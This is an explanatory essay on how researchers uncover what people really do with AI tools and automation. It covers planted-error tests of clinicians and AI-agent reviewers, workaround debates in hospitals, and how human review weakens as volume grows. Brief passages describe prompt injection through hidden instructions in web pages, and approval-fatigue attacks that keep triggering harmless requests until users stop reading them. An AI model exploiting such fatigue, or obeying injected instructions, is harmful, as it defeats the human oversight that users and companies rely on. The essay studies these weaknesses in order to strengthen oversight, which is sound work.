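When Amazon's engineers explain in writing why AI doesn't help them, their managers learn what the engineers choose to say about their work (work-as-disclosed). To learn what people do with a tool, researchers also follow them at work, record their screens, study the logs and plant known mistakes in the tool's output.

Suppose 20 doctors at an outpatient clinic use an AI scribe that drafts 1,000 notes a week. About 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, such as a missing allergy. The clinic's manager wants to know whether the doctors catch these errors before they sign.

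### Asking people

The easiest method is to ask the doctors. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) identified 11 workarounds in a Dutch hospital department through 17 interviews and observation of six people. The record system was not an AI tool, but staff had been working around it for more than two years.

None of the physicians admitted to sharing login details, but five support staff said it happened. Sharing them broke hospital policy, so the physicians had an obvious reason to keep quiet. Other habits stay hidden because people no longer find them unusual. One nurse said of the allergy warnings on her screen, "I hardly notice them anymore", and a physician thought many colleagues considered workarounds "part of the job". If an interviewer asks such people whether they work around the system, they may honestly say no.

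Observation missed even more in this study, where the researchers saw only 4 of the 11 workarounds and learned of the other 7 from interviews. They watched four physicians and two support staff for little more than an hour each, and they observed no nurses. If a physician uses a workaround once in an eight-hour day, an observer who stays one hour has about a one in eight chance of seeing it. The interviews took only about ten and a half hours in total. They worked best where people in one role could report what people in another wouldn't.

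### Watching first, then asking

In *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage*, Blijleven, Koelemeijer and Jaspers (2017) planned to observe staff before interviewing them. They expected staff to hide workarounds in interviews because managers might hold them accountable for breaking guidelines. For outpatient consultations, they planned to watch each person for four to six hours and then interview them for an hour. An interviewer who has watched someone work can ask a specific question, such as why they wrote a dose on paper at 10:40, which is much easier to answer than a general question about workarounds.

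For *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017) observed and interviewed 47 staff and made about 200 hours of recordings with a small camera facing the computer screen. They found 15 reasons for workarounds. Some staff had copied a colleague's habit, and others wrote on paper so they could pay attention to the patient. Another reason was a missing option, such as when a doctor needed to enter 3.75 mg of a drug and the system offered only 2.5 or 5 mg.

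Video preserves the order and timing of what people do, and researchers can replay it, but labelling it is slow. One researcher transcribed all the recordings. To check consistency, two people independently labelled a quarter of the transcripts, and they mostly agreed (agreement was 0.93, and a stricter reliability measure was 0.72). If each recorded hour took four hours to transcribe and label, which is a guess, the work would take 20 weeks. METR's labelling of developers' screens in ten-second steps was similarly laborious. A camera facing the screen also misses conversations in the corridor and can't show whether a doctor with a note open is reading it.

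An observer who follows the doctor can hear that conversation. Long fieldwork is the best way to find articulation work, such as how carefully Duke's nurses chose when to phone a physician. It also takes the most time per person studied. Lebovitz and colleagues spent 500 hours with radiologists, which would take one observer more than 12 full working weeks, and covered only three departments of one hospital. At the clinic, an observer might notice within two days that doctors leave their notes until the last patient has gone and then sign them all together, but it is easier to learn from the software's records how many doctors do this and how often.

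### Edit logs and process mining

The University of California, Irvine health system kept both the AI drafts and the clinicians' final text during its trials of AI scribes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) uses 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians, about five times as many people as Blijleven and colleagues observed. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) uses 98,331 pairs of draft and final text.

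Both studies were about wording, and their logs would have serious gaps as a measure of checking. Clinicians chose which AI sections to insert into a note, and the second study excluded pairs in which the final text was empty. If a doctor deleted a bad section and wrote nothing in its place, that deletion would be missing from the data. AI-drafted replies to patients raise a similar problem. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those. An analyst who saw only the edited drafts would miss the many that clinicians chose not to use.

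Researchers often measure editing by "edit distance", the number of changes needed to turn an AI tool's draft into the final text, but this doesn't measure how much the changes matter to the patient. Deleting "no" from "no known allergy to penicillin" counts as a tiny edit though it could save a life, while merely rearranging the headings counts as a large one. Override logs have a related weakness, since they record a decision but often not the reason for it.

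Process mining uses the timestamps software records for each event. An analyst compares the recorded sequence of events with the prescribed one. At the clinic, the doctor might be expected to open each draft after the consultation, correct it and sign it. The analysis can cover every doctor on every day, and it will flag a case where one doctor opened and signed 11 notes between 5:40 and 5:44 p.m.

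*Forging the LongSWORD* (Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, 2024) points out that such deviations are easy to detect but hard to interpret. The doctor may have signed without reading, a network fault may have delayed the drafts, or she may have read them earlier on another screen. Someone who knows the clinic has to work out which. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* notes that smaller companies often have no written process to compare the records with.

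Some workarounds also produce exactly the sequence of actions the manual requires. The nurse on the invented ward pressed "reviewed" for nine alerts, as required, and the system would show that she hadn't read them only if it also recorded which alerts she opened.

### Transcripts of work with AI agents

Unlike an event log, a transcript includes what the person asked for and how they reacted to the result. In February 2026, METR tried using transcripts as a cheaper alternative to trials of how much time AI saves. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. One AI model summarised long transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. METR then divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least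 one message.

The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. METR checked the model's estimates against 34 made by staff. On average, the two were within a factor of two to three of each other, and the model's were usually higher. That is close enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a twofold saving from a fourfold one.

METR treats the figures as soft upper bounds. Staff used the agent mainly where they expected it to help, and most didn't use it all day. They also did some tasks only because they had AI, and in one person's sample these made up about 47% of the estimated time. If a user quit a session without complaining, the model tended to count the task as a success, though the user may have given up.

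The method is especially poor at measuring checking. A developer who types one message and then reads the agent's code for half an hour is counted as working for ten minutes, so careful reading makes AI look faster than it was. The transcript would also look the same if the developer had been away from the desk. Transcripts are better at showing how people organise their work. The person with the largest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

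Epoch AI applied METR's approach to finished code by 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using three AI models to estimate how long each change would take without AI. The models agreed closely about which changes would take longer, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Model judges are therefore more useful for comparing this year's work with last year's than for calculating hours saved.

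The instructions given to an AI judge can matter even more than the choice of model. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to check notes from three commercial scribes against transcripts of the consultations. One model confirmed 9.3% of 1,295 suspected errors when told to reject every one it reasonably could, and 79% when given a lenient instruction. If the clinic's manager buys an automated audit, she should ask to see the instruction as well as the error count.

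Researchers can also use models to look for habits. In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) had models describe how people behaved in 2,774 sessions with coding agents and score each session on the traits they found. The traits helped to predict which sessions succeeded, but even combined with the developers' past success, they explained only about 10% of the variation in session success. Two people checked a sample of the scores, but only from a separate set of student tutoring sessions.

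### Planting known errors

To calculate how many errors people miss, researchers need to know where the errors are. Many airport X-ray systems make this possible by projecting stored images of weapons onto pictures of passengers' bags. Real weapons are so rare in baggage that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. The system tells screeners how they did and records their hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

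*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes similar tests for the people who review AI agents' activity inside AI companies. It cites American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. The paper reports finding no published test of these reviewers, though Anthropic's test of dangerous commands used the same idea with paid testers.

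At the clinic, the manager could start by watching the doctors handle 200 ordinary drafts. At a 2% error rate, she would expect about four errors, too few to measure how reliably the doctors catch them. If they caught two of four, the estimated catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93%. Somebody would also have to compare all 200 drafts with recordings of the consultations to find the errors.

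Suppose she plants 60 errors instead, three for each doctor, and the doctors catch 30. The catch rate is again 50%, but now the interval is much narrower:

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.5 ± 0.13, or roughly 37% to 63%.

If the clinic's safety analysis assumed that doctors would catch 90% of errors, it was wrong. But the interval assumes that catches are independent, so it should be wider if a few doctors account for most of the misses.

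The manager should spread the 60 errors over about three weeks, or 3,000 drafts. This raises the error rate from 2% to only about 4%, which shouldn't make the doctors suspicious. The errors must also look real. When screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such images will score higher without getting better at finding weapons.

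Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, warn that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error planted. Omissions are a particular problem. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. Clinicians may also find omissions hard to catch, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking.

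Suppose the clinic's 60 planted errors are 30 omissions and 30 false statements, and the doctors catch 8 of the omissions and 22 of the false statements. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits of AI-written notes and 23% in their own audit. At these rates, the doctors would catch 33% of the scribe's real errors if 86% of those errors were omissions, and 63% if 23% were.

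Gan and Gan also recommend counting false alarms, since a doctor who rejected every draft would catch every error. They combine both rates in a standard measure of how well people tell right from wrong:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Doctors who catch 50% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct drafts score 1.64. Doctors who catch 80% but wrongly change 30% score 1.37, so they are worse at telling good drafts from bad even though they catch more errors. But even with 100 wrong and 100 correct drafts, each score has a standard error of about 0.25, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

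### Why did the doctors miss them?

Logs and observation can help explain the 30 misses. Suppose the log shows that doctors signed 18 of these notes within ten seconds of opening them, too quickly to have read them properly, and mostly after five o'clock. An observer who stays until the evening would see that the doctors have no other time to do their notes because their patients are booked back to back.

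In the other 12 cases, doctors kept the note open for more than a minute and corrected something else. Ten of these notes omitted an allergy. When the observer asked about one, the doctor said that she doesn't check allergies because the nurse enters them. The nurse said that she stopped entering them when the scribe was introduced. Telling the doctors to read more slowly might have helped with the first 18 notes, but probably not with these ten.

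### Observer effects, harm and surveillance

People may behave differently when someone is watching. Blijleven and colleagues planned to leave the camera in place throughout, keep observers at a distance and tell staff that the study was about the record system, not about them. The clinic could also check its logs for this effect. If doctors normally sign a note after 20 seconds but take 70 when the observer is in the room, she isn't seeing their normal practice. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors don't avoid this problem, because people may suspect a test.

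A planted error could also harm a patient if a doctor misses it. The clinic's software should show the doctor the planted error as soon as she signs and restore the correct text before the note enters the record. Anthropic's test didn't need this safeguard because the dangerous command never ran. Doctors might still resent being deceived by their employer. Telling them beforehand that they will be tested, but not when, is fairer, though it probably makes them somewhat more alert.

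Observers may also see mistakes. The protocol by Blijleven and colleagues lets observers intervene only if a workaround poses a serious and direct threat. The observer first asks the person why they used the workaround, then tells them about the possible error. That order protects the research, but if a patient is about to get the wrong drug, the warning should come first.

The most difficult objection is that research can turn into surveillance. Blijleven and colleagues asked staff and patients for informed consent. They planned to blur patients' names, keep the recordings within the research team and store them on an encrypted drive that would erase itself after repeated wrong passwords. But they recruited participants partly through the hospital's directors, so some staff may have found it awkward to refuse.

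Researchers can study logs without asking for anyone's consent. An ethics board approved *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* and waived the need for consent, which seems reasonable for a study of wording across tens of thousands of old notes. But a manager could use the same logs to compare individual doctors, perhaps without ethics review. Fear of such monitoring can also distort the evidence, as it did with the Allegheny County workers who followed the score against their own judgement.

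Ranking the clinic's doctors by their results would be unfair as well. If each doctor is given three planted errors and has a true catch rate of 50%, one in eight, or two or three of the 20, would miss all three by bad luck. The clinic should publish only group results and promise in advance not to use them for discipline. Airports do judge individual screeners, but they test them frequently.

### Which methods answer which question?

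A clinic with little money should start with a few days of shadowing, because it is hard to know what to look for in the logs before someone has seen the work.

| Question | Useful combination |
|---|---|
| What do people do that managers don't know about? | Shadowing, then interviews with people in several roles |
| How common is a practice that an observer has seen? | Event or edit logs, plus someone who knows the workplace to interpret a sample |
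| How many of the tool's errors do people catch? | Realistic planted errors, plus a count of correct outputs that people wrongly change |
| Why do they miss the others? | Logs of the missed cases, then observation and interviews |
| Is AI saving more time than it did last year? | Transcripts, with the same model judge and instruction each time, plus human estimates for a sample |
| Do people use unapproved tools? | Confidential interviews and long shadowing, since the employer's logs don't cover private phones |

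## Are workarounds a source of safety or a slide into danger?

An observer who shadows nurses for a week may find that some of them scan a copy of the patient's barcode taped to the door frame instead of the one on the patient's wrist. Safety researchers disagree about whether a hospital should worry about such workarounds. Some believe that most shifts go well because people make these adjustments. Others believe that people get used to them after many shifts without a problem, and that accidents often start this way.

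Both groups accept that people depart from procedures all the time, usually without harm. They disagree about what the harmless days prove.

### Why things usually go right

Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations keep working when conditions change or surprise them. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Sidney Dekker are among its best-known researchers, and Hollnagel calls his version Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) applies Safety-II to health care and argues that things usually go right there because clinicians adjust their work to the conditions.

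On this view, the same adjustments lead to both good and bad outcomes. A nurse who prepares doses early may save ten minutes on most days, but sometimes the doctor will cancel the order after the dose is ready. A hospital that suppressed all such adjustments would lose many good outcomes along with the bad ones. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore don't want managers to think of adjustments as violations. They also want safety departments to study the cases that go right, since if one case in 10,000 goes wrong, 9,999 go right.

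Hollnagel and colleagues want managers to watch for conditions in which variation becomes hard to control, and to keep many of the older methods of finding and fixing failures, so they aren't defending every shortcut. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues contrast safety through centralized control with safety through "guided adaptability". Managers can provide that guidance only if nurses don't hide their practices from them.

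### How success can mislead

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and they eventually came to expect damaged seals.

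Vaughan concluded that the engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's own rules while doing this. So people can come to accept a growing danger without using workarounds, and a hospital that eliminated every workaround could still have this problem.

Scott Snook, a former army officer, described a different process in his 2000 book on a shootdown over northern Iraq. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Over time, each group involved had moved away from the written plan in ways that suited its own work, while still assuming that everyone else followed it. Snook called this practical drift. A departure from the rules that is sensible for the people who make it may endanger others who don't know about it.

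In 1997 the engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how pressure to save money and effort makes people drift towards the boundary of safe operation. They can't see the boundary, and they may not notice when they cross it because an accident doesn't always follow. Extra layers of protection can make this worse. If a nurse skips one of three checks, the other two usually prevent harm, so nobody notices the missed check.

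René Amalberti and colleagues applied this reasoning to health care in 2006. They argued that time-saving violations become routine and that managers tolerate them because the organisation benefits too. They thought hospitals should control how far such violations go, since abolishing them isn't realistic.

Bianchi and Ghirotto's *Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* (2021), based on interviews with 16 nurses at a Swiss hospital in 2019, shows what the early stages can feel like. The nurses treated protocols as open to exceptions. One sometimes skipped part of a protocol because "thirty seconds seems nothing, but it's a lot of time". Another went over the shift on the drive home and couldn't always remember whether they had done a particular task. If a skipped step was meant to prevent infection, the nurse would probably never learn whether skipping it had harmed anyone.

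The two schools overlap. *A very temporary operating instruction*, a study of air traffic control, describes resilience engineering and Safety-II as building on Rasmussen's 1997 work, and Dekker himself wrote the book *Drift into Failure*.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a sharp critic of Safety-II. In *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020), she complained that Safety-I, Hollnagel's name for the older approach, bears little resemblance to what safety engineers do. In a later paper on health care, *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), she points out that hospitals don't wait for an outbreak to sterilise their instruments.

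She also considers "things that go right" too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota more often while releasing more poison. Likewise, if doctors at an outpatient clinic sign every AI-drafted note by six o'clock, the day has gone right by one measure, even if ten of the notes omit an allergy.

Her most important objection concerns what people learn from success. In one of her examples, a real hospital introduced a new kind of operation for which patients needed a certain drug beforehand. The nurse left it out because of past experience, not carelessness. She had never given the drug in similar cases, and omitting it had never caused trouble. That experience no longer applied, but nobody told her that this operation was different. The usual handover between physician and nurse didn't cover the drug, and the electronic record didn't specify who should give it. Investigators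 traced the causes only after the third such omission.

The blog post *safe by design* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) responds to an earlier paper by Leveson. According to the post, Leveson believes that engineers who depend on human adaptation haven't done their job, whereas resilience researchers consider such dependence inevitable because every design is incomplete. The blogger agrees with both views. They are compatible because a hospital may need its nurses' improvisations and still be endangered by them.

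Leveson goes too far when she says she can't imagine why accident investigators would spend time on how things usually go right. Her reason is that "We trained people or designed devices to do those things", which describes work as imagined. Nobody at Duke had trained the nurses to read a patient's record before phoning about a sepsis alert. An investigator who assumed that work goes right because it follows the design would have missed this check, and the hospital might then have removed it without knowing.

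But she is right that a long run of good outcomes isn't enough to show that a practice is safe, and Hollnagel and colleagues give her some support. They call it a "safe bet" that whatever goes wrong has gone right many times before. A run of good outcomes is a reason to study the practice, but the study still has to find out why no harm occurred.

### Barcodes on door frames

Research on hospital medication, most of it from before modern AI tools, shows how one practice can be both protective and dangerous. To prevent mix-ups, nurses in many hospitals scan the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and the system raises an alarm if they don't match. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied such systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat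 in on meetings and analysed the logs of more than 300,000 doses.

One study of barcode scanning for hospital drugs identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses taped copies of patients' barcodes to door frames and carts, or wore them on belt rings. They carried several patients' drugs on one tray, and muted alarms that might wake people. Many of the causes were mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and carts didn't fit through doors. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan.

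In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses gave 31,772 doses, or 10.3% of the total, without a confirming scan of the drug. For about three quarters of these, the recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. A nurse with a patient in pain and a torn barcode has a good reason to go ahead. But over a later year at the same hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led users to change the drug or the patient, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. If the unscanned doses were equally likely to be wrong, about 120 mistakes a month would have got past the scanner, though nurses may have caught some by eye.

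Koppel and colleagues conclude that a workaround "may be beneficial, neutral, or dangerous" for patients. They didn't measure harm, so they can't say how often each was true. Scanning a copy of a patient's barcode, for example, lets a nurse record a drug without waking a sick patient, but the scanner then confirms only that the drug matches the copy. The risk is small if the nurse knows the patient well, but the system will approve the wrong drug if two patients swapped beds that afternoon.

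Workarounds were even more common in a Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020). It used data from four hospitals where observers had watched nurses without revealing their purpose. They saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%), according to a review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*. In an earlier analysis of the same data, the same team had found errors more often when nurses used a workaround. That counts against the optimistic view, although a rushed shift could produce both workarounds and errors.

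### Breaking rules to be a good nurse

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, asked how nurses feel about workarounds. Their ethnography covered six wards in two Australian hospitals with electronic medication records. It included observation on 91 shifts, 46 interviews and seven focus groups, with 113 participants in all. The article's ethics approval number suggests that the fieldwork dates from the early 2010s.

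Many nurses lowered their voices when they talked about workarounds and called their own "dodgy" or "naughty", but they also saw them as the mark of a resourceful nurse. One said that if two nurses really went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, patients would die waiting. She was surely exaggerating, but the ward didn't have enough staff to follow the rule.

Sometimes two safety rules conflicted. Nurses were supposed to take the computer cart to the bedside to check the patient's identity against the record. When a patient had a resistant infection, they often left the cart at the door so that it wouldn't carry bacteria to the next room. This made a medication error more likely, so they added further workarounds. Some wrote the patient's details on the medicine cup. Others had a colleague stand in the doorway and read the record aloud.

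Other practices depended on trust. For certain drugs, a second nurse had to witness the dose at the bedside, but some signed without going there. One nurse saw a colleague's willingness to do this for her as "a kind of validation". It may have shown respect, but it also removed a check for the patient. How much protection was lost is uncertain, because Debono and colleagues cite research suggesting that double checks achieve little unless the second nurse checks independently.

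Nurses also gave some medicines early and recorded them later, at the scheduled time, so that the record looked compliant. They usually told colleagues, to prevent a second dose. The arrangement resembles Snook's practical drift. It works as long as everyone on the ward knows about it, but a temporary nurse who trusts the record could give the drug again. An AI tool that reads the record would have the same false information, and nobody would think to tell it about the early dose.

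### Three hundred outputs without harm

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly treat language models' output as reliable, even though the models don't consistently follow instructions. He says companies let models take actions with real consequences and drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. He says organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

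The parallel with Challenger is good but incomplete. NASA's engineers could inspect the damaged seals after a flight. A company that doesn't check its model's outputs is in a worse position because it may have no damage to inspect. But people might also rely on models more because the models have improved, which would be a sensible response to evidence. Rehberger's argument applies where the only evidence is that nothing bad seems to have happened.

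A short calculation shows how little that evidence is worth. If each output has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that n outputs in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 outputs without harm establish with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 1%. An outpatient clinic that gets 1,000 AI-drafted notes a week would reach 300 in two days, but a harm rate of just under 1% would still mean nearly ten harmed patients a week. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 notes without harm. That would take 30 weeks, and the supplier may well change the model before then.

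Even the 1% depends on conditions that are often false:

- **Somebody would have noticed the harm.** If people notice only one harm in five, the limit rises from 1% to 5%. A missing allergy may do nothing until another doctor prescribes penicillin a year later.
- **The cases are independent.** Suppose the 300 notes cover ten kinds of consultation, and the scribe handles each kind either always safely or always harmfully. The clinic then has ten separate tests, not 300, and the limit is about 26%.
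- **The future resembles the past.** Three hundred harmless web pages reveal almost nothing about the next one if an attacker wrote it.

The calculation also assumes that nobody was checking. If doctors corrected the drafts, 300 harmless notes show that the scribe and the doctors are safe together. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a harmful error and the doctors catch every one. The record is perfect, but if the clinic stops reviewing because of it, it should expect six harmful notes in the next 300.

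### Six questions about a practice

A clean record is weak evidence that a workaround is safe, so a judgement has to rest mainly on how the practice works. Leveson, drawing on Rasmussen, says people can rescue a system only if they have information that shows something is wrong, get it in time, and have some way to intervene. These conditions raise the questions of whether people get timely feedback and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Snook's helicopter case is a reason to ask who else knows about the practice, and the case of the nurse who wasn't told about the new operation is a reason to ask what happens when conditions change.

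Two more questions come from the medication studies. Does the practice add or remove a barrier, meaning anything that can stop a mistake before it does harm? And who bears the risk? The table applies all six questions to a Duke nurse who reads a patient's record before phoning about an alert, an Allegheny County caseworker who sets aside a high risk score, and a developer who approves an agent's command without reading it.

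| Question | Nurse's chart check | Caseworker's override | Reflexive approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it add or remove a barrier? | Adds a check | Replaces a default investigation with a judgement | Removes a check |
| Does the operator get feedback? | Some, from the physician on the phone | Little, and often too late | Only if something visibly breaks |
| Can others see it? | Not at first, but it later became official | Yes, a supervisor has to justify it | No, it looks like a careful approval |
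| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Yes, unless the call comes too late | A later report can prompt an investigation but can't undo an injury | Often for code, often not for deletions or leaked passwords |
| Who bears the risk? | The patient | The child and the family | The developer, colleagues and customers |
| Does it survive a change in the tool? | Probably, since the nurse uses the record itself | Only if the worker has independent information | Poorly, because the habit remains when the agent gets new powers |

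The chart check does well on most questions. Waiting to phone until the physician has time is a separate practice and does worse, because it adds no check, uses up the warning time, and leaves the patient with a risk they don't know about. Calling both "the nurses' workaround" would hide this difference.

The override is harder to judge because it removes a safeguard for a child in danger but protects a safe family from an unnecessary investigation. A caseworker who overrides the score because she knows the father is in jail would still have that reason if the county changed the model, but one who relies on a mistaken theory about the score may not. The written justification is useful because it lets a supervisor ask which kind of reason the caseworker had.

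Reflexive approval does badly on nearly every question. It is especially misleading because the software still records that a person approved the command, so a safety analyst may count on a barrier that no longer exists. The practice is less worrying if the developer reflexively approves only requests to read harmless public files, though that would change if the agent could send what it had read to an outside server.

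### When the answers conflict

Counting the favourable answers won't settle a hard case. A nurse who leaves the cart outside an isolation room adds a barrier against infection but weakens a barrier against giving the wrong drug. The hospital would have to compare how often each kind of harm occurs and how serious it is. It might also be able to avoid the choice, for example by keeping a cheap tablet computer in the room.

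Feedback can mislead too. A nurse who prepares six patients' medicines together sees every morning that the round finished on time, but she may see a mix-up only once in several years, so her experience mostly encourages her to continue. Developers who approve commands quickly are in much the same position.

Making work more visible can also make staff less open about it. At one of the Australian hospitals, a warning next to the patient's name showed everyone that a medicine was late, and nurses took it as a sign of personal failure. At the other, the warning appeared only after someone opened the patient's record, and nurses generally saw it as a reminder. Some nurses in the study marked late medicines as "delayed" to clear the warning. A hospital that makes practices more visible so it can punish staff will probably learn less about how they work.

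If the answers to these questions conflict, irreversible harm combined with poor feedback should usually weigh most, because people can't learn from small mistakes and the first clear warning may be an accident. A practice that others can see and anyone can undo within a minute deserves more tolerance, even if it breaks a rule.

### The part played by hindsight

Suppose 1,000 nurses each leave the cart outside an isolation room once, and one of them gives a patient the wrong drug. All 1,000 made the same decision with the same information, but the hospital will probably regard that one as careless and the other 999 as sensible, if it notices them. Nurses in the Australian study expected to be judged this way. One casual nurse, whom managers sometimes put in charge of a ward against hospital policy, said that after an incident she would be "hung out to dry".

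Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, had a good reason for refusing to give fluids to the woman with the dialysis catheter. If she had died of sepsis that night, an investigator could have described his refusal as ignoring both the alert and the protocol.

Some judgements change for good reasons, since an accident can reveal a danger that nobody knew about. But that new information is about the practice, so it applies equally to everyone who followed it. A hospital can limit the effect of hindsight by writing down its answers to the six questions when it first discovers a practice. After an accident, it could also give reviewers the facts without telling them how the patient fared. If the reviewers would have approved the decision, the hospital has no good reason to blame the nurse, though it may still have a good reason to change the practice.

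## Which hazards does field evidence reveal that design-time analyses miss?

A hospital that finds nurses scanning a copied barcode should recheck its hazard list as well as judge the practice. In design-time analysis, analysts study hazards before a tool goes into use, and they assume that controls such as human review will work as written. The adaptations that field researchers have observed suggest seven ways in which this assumption fails once the tool is in use.

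Analysts have had little published evidence to draw on. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) charted 275 publications and found that only 13 included measures of workflow or human response, such as override rates. The true number may be somewhat higher because they worked mainly from titles and abstracts.

### Review weakens as the volume grows

Analysts typically enter human review in the hazard list once, with a single estimate of how many errors it catches. But the tool's output can double while the number of reviewers stays the same, and reviewers who see mostly good outputs get used to approving them.

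There is direct evidence of this in software work. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time, and that the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' proposed changes hadn't become smaller. Approval rose more with each reviewer's own experience than with the date, which counts somewhat against the explanation that the agents simply got better. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a backlog. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people likewise stopped far fewer of the dangerous ones late in a session than early on.

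Deadlines can have the same effect within hours. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability of confirmation prompts. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause this fatigue. An attacker could, for example, keep triggering harmless approval requests until the user stops reading them.

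Review can also run short when people need it most. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model a system in which software handles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a fixed team of experts. Suppose the team can review 250 cases a week and normally gets 200. If the patients change and the software becomes less reliable, 300 cases a week may need review, and the backlog then grows by 50 a week. The team can let cases wait or let some through unreviewed. Wang and Rachev prove that, in their model, beyond a certain level of workload and unreliability, no rule for choosing cases can maintain safety without an endlessly growing queue. This result is mathematical rather than observed in the field, but a hazard list with a single figure for review omits the problem.

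### Safety can rest on work that nobody recorded

Duke's weekly reports left out the nurses' calls and chart reviews. A manager looking for savings would see a tool that works well and nurses who seem to contribute little to it. If the manager cuts a nursing post on the strength of those good results, the results may not last.

Such work also occurs outside hospitals. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarises a field study at two waste-work sites, where workers continually adjusted, troubleshot and repaired an AI system. The study calls this "patchwork", meaning human effort that fills the gap between what people claim the system does and what it actually does.

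The evidence that cutting such work causes harm is indirect. Ford put 350 experienced engineers on vehicle quality after automated checks gave disappointing results. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, quotes a Ford vice president, Charles Poon, who said the company had "mistakenly" thought that AI and its design requirements would be enough for a high-quality product. Ford seems to have underestimated what its engineers contributed, but the accounts leave room for doubt. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, reports that Ford fired many engineers in favour of AI and then rehired them, while Illingworth writes that only some of the 350 were former employees. Illingworth also dates their return to June, the month in which Ford came top among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. Unless they returned earlier, they can't have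 had much to do with that result.

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. According to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*, the staff union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The bank later reversed the decision and admitted an error, as Information Age reported. The managers misjudged a workload, which is how the hazard starts, but nobody has shown that the 45 people were doing hidden safety work.

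A staffing plan can also leave out the work that automation creates. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) models how public-sector teams might reorganise around AI. In its model, 92% of the staff time available for redeployment goes to work that only people can do, mostly supervising the automation, such as checking its output and handling exceptions. A manager who counts every automated hour as a saving would have nobody to do this work.

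### A check can fail together with the model

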